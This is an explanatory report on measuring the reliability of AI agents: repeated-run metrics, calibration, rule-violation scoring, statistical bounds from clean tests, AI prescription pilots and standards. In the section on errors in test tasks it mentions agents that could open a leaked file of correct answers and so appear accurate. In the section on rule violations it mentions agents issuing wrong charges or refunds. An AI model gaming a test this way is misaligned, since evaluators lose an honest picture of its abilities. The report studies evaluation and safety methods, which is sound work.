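For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Pass@k makes sense in programming because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. A shop usually has only one attempt, because the first payment it sends goes to the customer.

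If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in five runs, pass^2 is 3/10 and pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Simply squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36, and this shortcut is too high on average. The estimates remain rough when n is small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a task without any observed success may still have a success probability above zero. If the true probability is 20%, all five runs fail about a third of the time.

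In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks. Newer models are still inconsistent. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 88% of tasks (pass@3), but succeeded in all three on only 59% (pass^3). For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83% and 58%.

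A benchmark that grades tasks on a scale also needs a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked agents by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75, then with other marks. Marks between 0.70 and 0.80 changed the ranking little. With a mark of 0.90, the rank correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74, which means that roughly one pair of agents in eight swapped places.

### Consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The metrics cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks.

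The first consistency metric compares the results of repeated runs. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks

| Successes in five runs | pass@2 | pass^2 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The measure also counts all failures as the same outcome, even if the refund agent pays too much in one run and cancels the order in another.

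The number of runs also affects the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but by luck some tasks will have more successes than failures, or the reverse, so its average score is 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three. An earlier formula had a worse flaw, according to the project's website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It gave a zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in three of five runs or four of five. The project changed the formula after four outside readers noticed the problem.

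Two more metrics compare the agent's actions between runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, the refund agent might look up the order, read the policy, pay and email the customer. In a second run, it reads the policy before looking up the order. The frequencies match, for a score of 1, but two of the four positions differ, for a score of 0.5. In a third run, it keeps the original order but refuses instead of paying, and both scores against the first run are 0.75. The two metrics therefore average 0.75 for both a harmless swap and a reversed decision.

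Actions that change something deserve more weight than lookups. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that each additional deviation in an action that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on τ-bench's airline tasks and up to 96% on its retail tasks. An assessor of the refund agent should therefore compare payments separately from lookups.

The last consistency metric covers resources such as cost and time. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages the results and takes e to the power of minus that average. If a complaint costs 5 cents on average with a standard deviation of 2 cents, the score for cost is e^(−0.4), or 0.67.

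### Robustness

The three robustness metrics have the same formula:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

One robustness test changes the wording of the request, another changes the format of the data and tools, and a third makes tools fail. If a refund agent handles 80% of complaints correctly, and 72% after testers reword them, its score for rewording is 72 divided by 80, or 0.9.

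A ratio of averages can hide changes in individual cases. If rewording turned 10 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes, the score would still be 1, although 20 customers would get a different result. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests instead, comparing the number of successes on each task before and after a change.

### Confidence

Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Other methods use the model's internal probabilities, but companies that rent a model often can't see these. There are three metrics:

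calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

discrimination = pairs in which the success has higher confidence / all pairs of one success and one failure

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

To assess calibration, the tester groups tasks with similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In the Brier score, the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Many texts define the score without subtracting from 1, in which case a lower score is better.

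Suppose three refund agents each handle 70 of 100 complaints correctly.

| Agent's stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.71 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1 | 0.97 |

The first two agents have almost the same Brier score, but the second is more useful to the shop, which can let it act alone when its confidence is above 90% and send all other complaints to an employee. The first agent's confidence is right on average but doesn't help the shop tell which complaints it will handle correctly. The table counts ties as half, as is usual. The paper's formula counts them as zero, which would lower the first agent's discrimination to 0.

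The Brier score that Rabanser and colleagues use depends on accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, even though it is no better at telling its successes from its failures.

### Rule violations and their severity

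An agent can complete a task and still break a rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that τ-bench can count a return as a success even if the agent never asked the customer to confirm it. The two safety metrics are meant to capture such cases:

compliance = runs without a violation / all runs

harm severity = 1 − average weight of the worst violation in each violating run

The weights are 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Despite its name, the second metric is high when the harm is low. The two combine into

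safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

If an agent commits a violation of weight 1 in 1% of tasks, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a violation of weight 0.25 in 4% of tasks gets the same score, since 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The scores are equal even though the first agent might have emptied an account and the second might only have skipped a minor procedural step.

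To deal with rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three groups. Good consistency therefore cannot offset a disaster, but the safety score still combines frequency and severity. Its components do distinguish the two agents. The first scores 0.99 for compliance and 0 for harm severity, while the second scores 0.96 and 0.75. A count of violations at each level of severity would be clearer still. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts similar metrics without a composite score and requires minimum results that are set before testing.

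### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent books, changes and refunds flights for a simulated customer.

In the paper, the researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They turned off random word choice where the models allowed it, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. They also ran five reworded versions of each task, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, they changed the format of data and tools and injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

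They conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but rewording lowered accuracy considerably for some. Calibration improved markedly in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Even on τ-bench, only the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were of some use for identifying which answers to trust.

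This table shows τ-bench results from the tracker's pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
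| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

These percentages fit three runs per task rather than five. For example, 62 successes in 78 attempts is 79.5%, but no number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to that figure. With three runs, an outcome consistency of 0.83 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six, although its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower.

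The overall score can be misleading, as Claude 3 Haiku's results show. The model failed four out of five attempts, but it failed consistently, and rewording the prompts could hardly lower its accuracy further. On GAIA, according to the tracker's *Benchmark* page, the model with the lowest accuracy (12.9%) has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with the three models ranked highest for reliability.

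This also complicates the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy. Across both benchmarks, the lowest-ranked model has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but the reliability score had much less room to rise. The highest-ranked model's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the lowest-ranked model's for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability. Results for individual metrics, such as outcome consistency, are firmer evidence that some aspects of reliability have improved little.

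Scores also depend on the benchmark. On the tracker's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so a shop can't assume that a good score on other tasks will apply to refunds.

In late November 2026, the tracker still had no model newer than May. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 but measures only repeated success. In one of its three groups of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so it got each task right either every time or never. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts. Newer models can therefore be consistent on some tasks, though this may also mean that they fail every time.

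### Faults that the agent never saw

The finding that agents handle tool failures better than rewording is weaker than it looks, because the program that injected faults also retried the failed calls up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Going by the published code, a fault reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or 2.1%. An agent making ten tool calls in a task would therefore meet at least one fault about 19% of the time, whereas rewording affected every run of the reworded tasks. A shop testing how its agent copes with payment service timeouts needs the errors to reach the agent.

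Rewording can also change a request's meaning by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a request with three checked bags becomes one with three bags, which could change the fee. That example used stronger rewording than the main results did, but it shows why someone should read the reworded requests before attributing a drop in accuracy to the agent.

### Errors in the test tasks

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The tracker's *Benchmark* page on this subset lists the faults. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous, or impossible because they referred to dates in the past.

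Removing these tasks changed the scores substantially. In an earlier version of the tracker, the accuracy of *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a setting with more reasoning, rose from 51.6% on all 50 tasks to 67.7% on the remaining 26. Its calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its overall reliability from 0.76 to 0.81. A wrong answer key lowers calibration because an agent that is confident and right is scored as overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve across models, because an agent can give the same answer every time whether or not the key is correct.

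Each task in the smaller set accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy, and 26 tasks are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

The tracker lists three leaks in GAIA that the researchers closed before the final version, including a file of correct answers that agents could open and copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up the answers can appear both accurate and consistent without being able to do the task.

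### A language model as judge

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which rates whether the agent broke a rule in each run and how badly. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may be unreliable and list human validation as future work.

The conversion from the judge's ratings to weights is also lenient. The judge rates severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Scores that the instructions label medium get a weight of 0.25.

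GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench. Its compliance of 0.936 means that five of 78 runs had violations, and its harm severity of 0.40 means that the average weight in those five runs was 0.6. Five weights can average 0.6 only if at least one of them is 1, so at least one run included a violation in the most serious category. A risk assessor should start by reading the log of that run, which matters more than the score. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

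### Whether better models make these metrics unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, but only for an agent that never fails. Such an agent is consistent by definition and can truthfully state 100% confidence. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two with equal accuracy can still fail in different ways, like the two at the start of this section.

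The formula for outcome consistency shows how accurate an agent must be before the objection holds. For accuracy a, the score can range from (2a − 1)² to 1. At 80% accuracy the range is 0.36 to 1, so accuracy reveals little about consistency. At 99% it is 0.96 to 1, so measuring consistency on the same benchmark adds little. Even 99% accuracy does not establish robustness, because an agent that achieves it on neatly written complaints may do much worse on carelessly written ones.

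None of the twelve metrics measures reliability in the classical engineering sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate this probability for agents in general, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no fixed mix of requests or set of conditions. A single shop is better placed to do so because it can use its policy to define a wrong refund and draw test cases from its own complaints.

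### Applying the metrics to the loan model

Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score require only a stated probability and an outcome, so they also apply to an ordinary classifier such as the loan model. Here the probability is the estimated chance of default rather than the system's confidence in its own work. If the model estimates a 5% chance of default for a group of borrowers and 7% of them default, its calibration error for that group is 2 percentage points. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the defaulter had the higher estimate. The bank can calculate these metrics only for applicants it accepted.

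The Brier score needs a baseline here because defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that estimates 5% for everyone scores 0.95 without distinguishing one borrower from another. The bank should report how far its model's score exceeds that baseline.

The bank can also test robustness to faults and changed formats, such as a late file from the credit bureau or a date in a different format. Measuring the share of decisions that change is more informative than basing the ratio on accuracy, since a faulty model that approved everyone would still be right about 95% of these borrowers. For a model that takes only numbers as input, the bank can change an applicant's income by a few euros, instead of rewording the input, and see whether the decision changes.

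The bank would learn almost nothing from measuring outcome consistency, because a fixed scoring formula always gives the same application the same result. The bank could retrain the model on different samples of past loans and compare the decisions, but that would test the training process rather than the model in use. The two metrics for action sequences don't apply, because the loan model takes no actions.

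The compliance metric can be reused wherever the bank has written rules, such as the 90-day limit on credit reports, and a program can check those rules without a language model as judge. To measure severity, the bank must choose its own weights. If it counts only its losses from defaults, wrongly refusing a good applicant will carry almost no weight, however much the refusal harms the applicant.

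## Reliability: how much testing a low failure rate requires

An agent that passed all 26 of the sound airline tasks in τ-bench would have no failures on record, but its true failure rate could still be several per cent. Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

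1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)
3. p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact bound is 10.9% for 26 tests and 0.3% for 1,000. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the bound. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what the assessor knew before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

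If the shop tolerates one wrong refund above €500 per 10,000 requests, it needs 29,956 test requests without such an error. An agent whose true error rate equals the tolerance would pass that test 5% of the time, and an agent with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time. The shop therefore needs either an agent with an error rate well below the tolerance or a longer test that allows for some failures. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n after one failure and about 6.3/n after two.

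### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

In autumn 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

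If no failures occurred, the results would support a failure rate below about 3% after 100 patients and below about 0.6% after 500. If the second stage's 500 patients are in addition to the first 100, the combined bound is 0.5%. These bounds are calculated from the patient numbers and are not the regulator's criterion for moving to the next stage. In the third stage, only the prescriptions that a physician reviews would count towards n.

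The bounds also depend on what counts as a failure. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance of 100 patients without a disagreement is 1.7%. Having 100 patients without a failure is therefore realistic only if "failure" means something more serious than a disagreement, such as a harmful prescription.

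Utah has a separate pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot reviews 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. Some of the disagreements may have been harmless, but an assessor would have to read those cases before concluding that there were no failures.

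Outsiders may be able to check the count for the acne pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to give de-identified patient data to state-vetted auditors for statistical validation. It also states that the permission is not an endorsement of the technology.

### Targets in safety engineering

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and similar equipment work with much lower rates. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. Each level is a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per demand if the safety function rarely has to act, or for dangerous failures per hour if it acts often or continuously. The clean tests and clean hours in this table are calculated from the 95% bound and are enough only for the upper end of each range.

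| Level | Failures per demand | Clean tests | Failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

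On failure rate alone, 500 acne prescriptions without a failure would fall in the range for level 2. Civil aviation is stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which it puts at about one per billion flight hours or less. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

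Nobody runs such tests. Engineers instead calculate hardware failure rates from the known rates of the parts, and regulators set stricter requirements for developing and checking software when a failure could be more severe. Neither approach is easy to apply to a neural network, which has no parts with known failure rates and no written design to check line by line.

### What testing alone cannot show

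Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot establish such low rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record says about the future. If an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, then after t hours without a failure

probability of s more hours without a failure = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 10 failure-free hours is 99%, but of another 1,000 it is only 50%. To be confident about a billion hours of use, one would need far more than a billion hours of testing.

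Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that developers can't avoid lengthy testing by having several teams write the program separately and combining the outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together far less often. But confirming that independence by testing would take about as long as testing for the low rate directly.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion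 miles at the human rate.

Real fleets have since grown much larger than 100 cars. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles without a human driver, which is less than half the mileage that a test based on deaths requires even if none occur. Crashes with injuries are far more frequent, so the same mileage gives a much more precise estimate of their rate. In Waymo's published comparisons, its cars have far fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

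Converting a count of failures into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles, hours or requests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed disengagements of test cars in California. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and its competitor Zoox had 58, but Waymo had 0.08 per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.59. Collections of AI incidents rarely include exposure, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not their rates.

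### Tests that resemble use

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Software engineers describe these conditions with an operational profile, a list of the kinds of request a system receives and how often each occurs. Suppose the refund agent has this profile:

| Complaint | Share of requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 80% | 0.1% |
| Damaged goods | 15% | 1% |
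| Return from abroad | 5% | 10% |

The overall failure rate is 0.08% + 0.15% + 0.5% = 0.73%. If the testers leave out returns from abroad, they will measure about 0.24%, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct this. The shop can instead test each kind of complaint separately and weight the results by their real shares, which also lets it run more tests on the rare kinds.

The profile can change after the test. If the shop starts advertising in other countries and returns from abroad rise to 20% of requests, the failure rate triples to 2.2%, although the agent is the same. Fraudsters change the profile on purpose by reusing any wording that works, so a failure rate for ordinary customers does not predict losses from fraud.

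### Clustered tests and correlated errors

Test items are often variations on one another. Suppose the shop writes 100 complaints and has a language model reword each of them ten times, for a total of 1,000 tests. An agent that fails one version will probably fail others. With m tests per cluster and a correlation r between results in the same cluster,

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

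The same correction applies to a panel of auditors who tend to miss the same faults. At r = 0.5, the 1,000 tests give as much information as about 182 independent tests (1,000/5.5). If the agent fails 50 of the 1,000, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 3.6% to 6.4% if the shop ignores the clustering and 1.8% to 8.2% if it accounts for it. If the agent fails none, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.6%, instead of the 0.3% the shop would get by ignoring the clustering.

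This problem is more severe for the loan model because all borrowers live in the same economy. If the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.01, then 10,000 loans from one year provide as much information about the long-run default rate as 99 independent loans. A bank that has tested its model on several million loans, all from good years, may know very little about how the model would perform in a recession.

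Pan and colleagues found a similar effect in the driving data. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by an estimated 2.1% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Accounting for this extra variation raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 and gives a 95% interval from a fall of 5.1% to a rise of 1%. Assuming independence would narrow the interval to between a fall of 4.2% and a rise of 0.1%, making progress look probable. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring rather than report an improvement.

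Errors can also coincide between agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. An assessor therefore can't multiply two such agents' failure rates to get the chance that both fail, and the same applies to auditors that share a language model.

### Changes to the system

A measured failure rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that the operator must then retest whatever the change affects. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 refunds a month by hand and its supplier updates the language model every two months. The shop can then check only 2,000 refunds per version. Even if it finds no failures, that gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate, which is too high to show that the system meets a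 tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

Most updates leave most of a system's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all earlier results after every update would be too strict. But the old results can't show which behaviour is unchanged. One compromise is to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update and add cases for whatever the update was meant to change. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each modification as a repair, with its own version number and tests.

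### Ways to support lower rates

Stress tests create conditions in which failures are likely. Suppose a payment service times out in 0.1% of calls. The shop simulates 1,000 timeouts, and in 50 of them the agent pays twice. The estimated rate of double payments from this cause is 0.1% × 5%, or 1 in 20,000 payments. The shop would probably have seen no such double payments in 1,000 ordinary tests. Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways to accelerate tests: running more tasks, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and worsening the operating conditions, for example by making tools fail. Testers can estimate the failure rate in real use from a stress test only if they know how often the stressful condition occurs, and the test doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought of.

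Another approach is to estimate the probability that each query produces a certain bad output, even if that output never appears in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. As a simplified example, suppose a tester estimates how likely each complaint is to make the refund agent reveal another customer's address. The highest probability is 1 in 10 million among 100 complaints, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest probability among a million complaints will be 1 in 1,000.

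The forecasts by Jones and colleagues worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Estimating very small probabilities also requires many repeated runs or access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

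Monitoring after release covers far more cases than any test, but it records only the failures that someone notices. If monitoring detects a share d of all failures and finds none in n cases, the bound on the failure rate is about 3/(nd). For 10,000 refunds and d = 30%, the bound is 0.1%, compared with 0.03% if every failure were detected. The shop can estimate d by planting known errors and measuring what share its staff find.

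Assessors can also combine tests with prior evidence, such as experience with similar systems. Suppose this evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that the agent's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, with the remaining 10% on a rate of 1 in 100. After 500 tests without a failure, Bayes' rule raises the 90% to 99.9%. But if the other possible rate is 1 in 1,000, the same tests raise it only to 93.4%, because an agent with that rate would also pass all 500 more than half the time. Most of the confidence then comes from the prior evidence, so an auditor should examine that evidence at least as closely as the tests.

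### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a capability measure that specifies a reliability level. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR then fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

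| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 18 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in June 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

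The choice of success rate can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Most businesses need a success rate above 80%. If the fitted curve has its usual logistic shape and still holds at 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures extrapolate far beyond the published success rates, so they indicate only how steeply the horizon drops as the required success rate rises.

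The hours measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent runs before it fails. A three-hour horizon therefore can't be compared with a target failure rate per flight hour. The horizon also doesn't show what happens in failed attempts, where the agent might report that it couldn't do the task or might delete a database.

### Severity and recovery

Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. They give no measurements, but the claim is plausible for any agent with access to payments or databases. Such a distribution makes averages unreliable. Suppose 999 of 1,000 wrong refunds cost €40 each and one costs €400,000, so the average is €440. A shop that examines a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing the expensive one, and would then put the average at €40.

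A longer test helps little here, because the shop would need thousands of failures to estimate how often the worst kind occurs. Setting the payment software to reject any refund above €100 is more effective. The shop then has to test that limit, which is much easier than establishing that the agent will never try to exceed it.

Losses also depend on how quickly someone notices a failure and whether they can undo it. Pan and colleagues therefore add recoverability to the usual dimensions of reliability, with measures such as the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and how often attempts to reverse an action succeed. If the refund agent starts paying every refund twice after an update, at 60 refunds an hour and €50 each, the shop loses €750 if it notices within 15 minutes and €72,000 if it takes a day. The shop may be able to claim the second payments back from its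 customers. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop cannot undo the disclosure, so the time to detection matters less than the share of such emails that a check blocks before they are sent.

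## How far the metrics have been standardised across systems and sectors

A standard that fixed only the formula for a failure rate would not make figures comparable, because organisations could still define failure differently. Suppose two shops test the same refund agent on the same 1,000 complaints. The agent pays a wrong amount 30 times, and four of those payments are wrong by more than €500. Both shops divide failures by requests, but the first counts every wrong amount as a failure and reports a rate of 3%, while the second counts only errors above €500 and reports 0.4%.

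A standard can fix up to five things:

- Vocabulary: what counts as a failure, a log entry or an explanation.
- Test procedure: which complaints to use, how many runs each one gets, and who decides what the right refund was.
- Reporting format: what has to accompany the number, such as the model version and the number of tests.
- Formula: how to turn the observations into a number.
- Pass mark: the value at which the system is good enough.

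A standard can define some parts of a metric and leave others open. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, prescribes a formula but no pass mark. A contract might instead set a pass mark of "99% accuracy" without defining what counts as an error.

### What the existing documents fix

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies for industry and electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI. In July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The table covers the committee's documents most relevant to the five properties, and several from other organisations.

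| Document | Status | What it mainly fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059, quality of AI systems | 2023 edition, revision in preparation | Vocabulary: names qualities such as robustness and transparency |
| ISO/IEC 4213, performance of classifiers | 2022 specification, broader standard in preparation | Formulas and test procedure |
| ISO/IEC 24029, robustness of neural networks | Published in parts | Test procedure |
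| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Published in 2025 | Vocabulary and a catalogue of methods |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Final draft in June 2026 | Vocabulary and a format for log entries |
| NIST's Measure function | 2023 version, under revision | Procedure for choosing metrics and documenting gaps |
| ETSI's 18 data-quality metrics | Published in 2026 | Measures of data, not of a system's outputs |
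| Singapore's AI Verify | In use since 2022 | Test procedure and reporting format |
| Best practice from the international network of government AI institutes | Published in July 2026 | Test procedure |

The ISO/IEC documents, NIST's framework and AI Verify set no pass marks for the five properties. AI Verify comes closest to a ready-made test because it includes software that checks a classifier for fairness, robustness and explainability and then produces a report. Its explainability test lists the features that most influenced the model, but the bank would still have to test whether this explanation is faithful.

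Classifier performance has the most settled formulas, but a bank comparing two loan models on past loans must still decide which measure matters. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that would have defaulted, and recall is the share of defaulters that the model would have refused.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 | 300 |
| Defaulters among them | 300 | 180 |
| Precision | 37.5% | 60% |
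| Recall | 60% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 95.6% |

Model B has higher precision and accuracy, and model A has higher recall. Approving everyone would be 95% accurate, which is higher than model A's accuracy. Compared with B, model A wrongly refuses 380 more people and misses 120 fewer defaulters. Model A is therefore the better choice if a missed default costs more than 380/120, or about 3.2, times as much as a wrongful refusal. No committee can calculate the ratio of these two costs for all lenders, and the bank and its applicants would probably disagree about it.

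### What the AI Act requires

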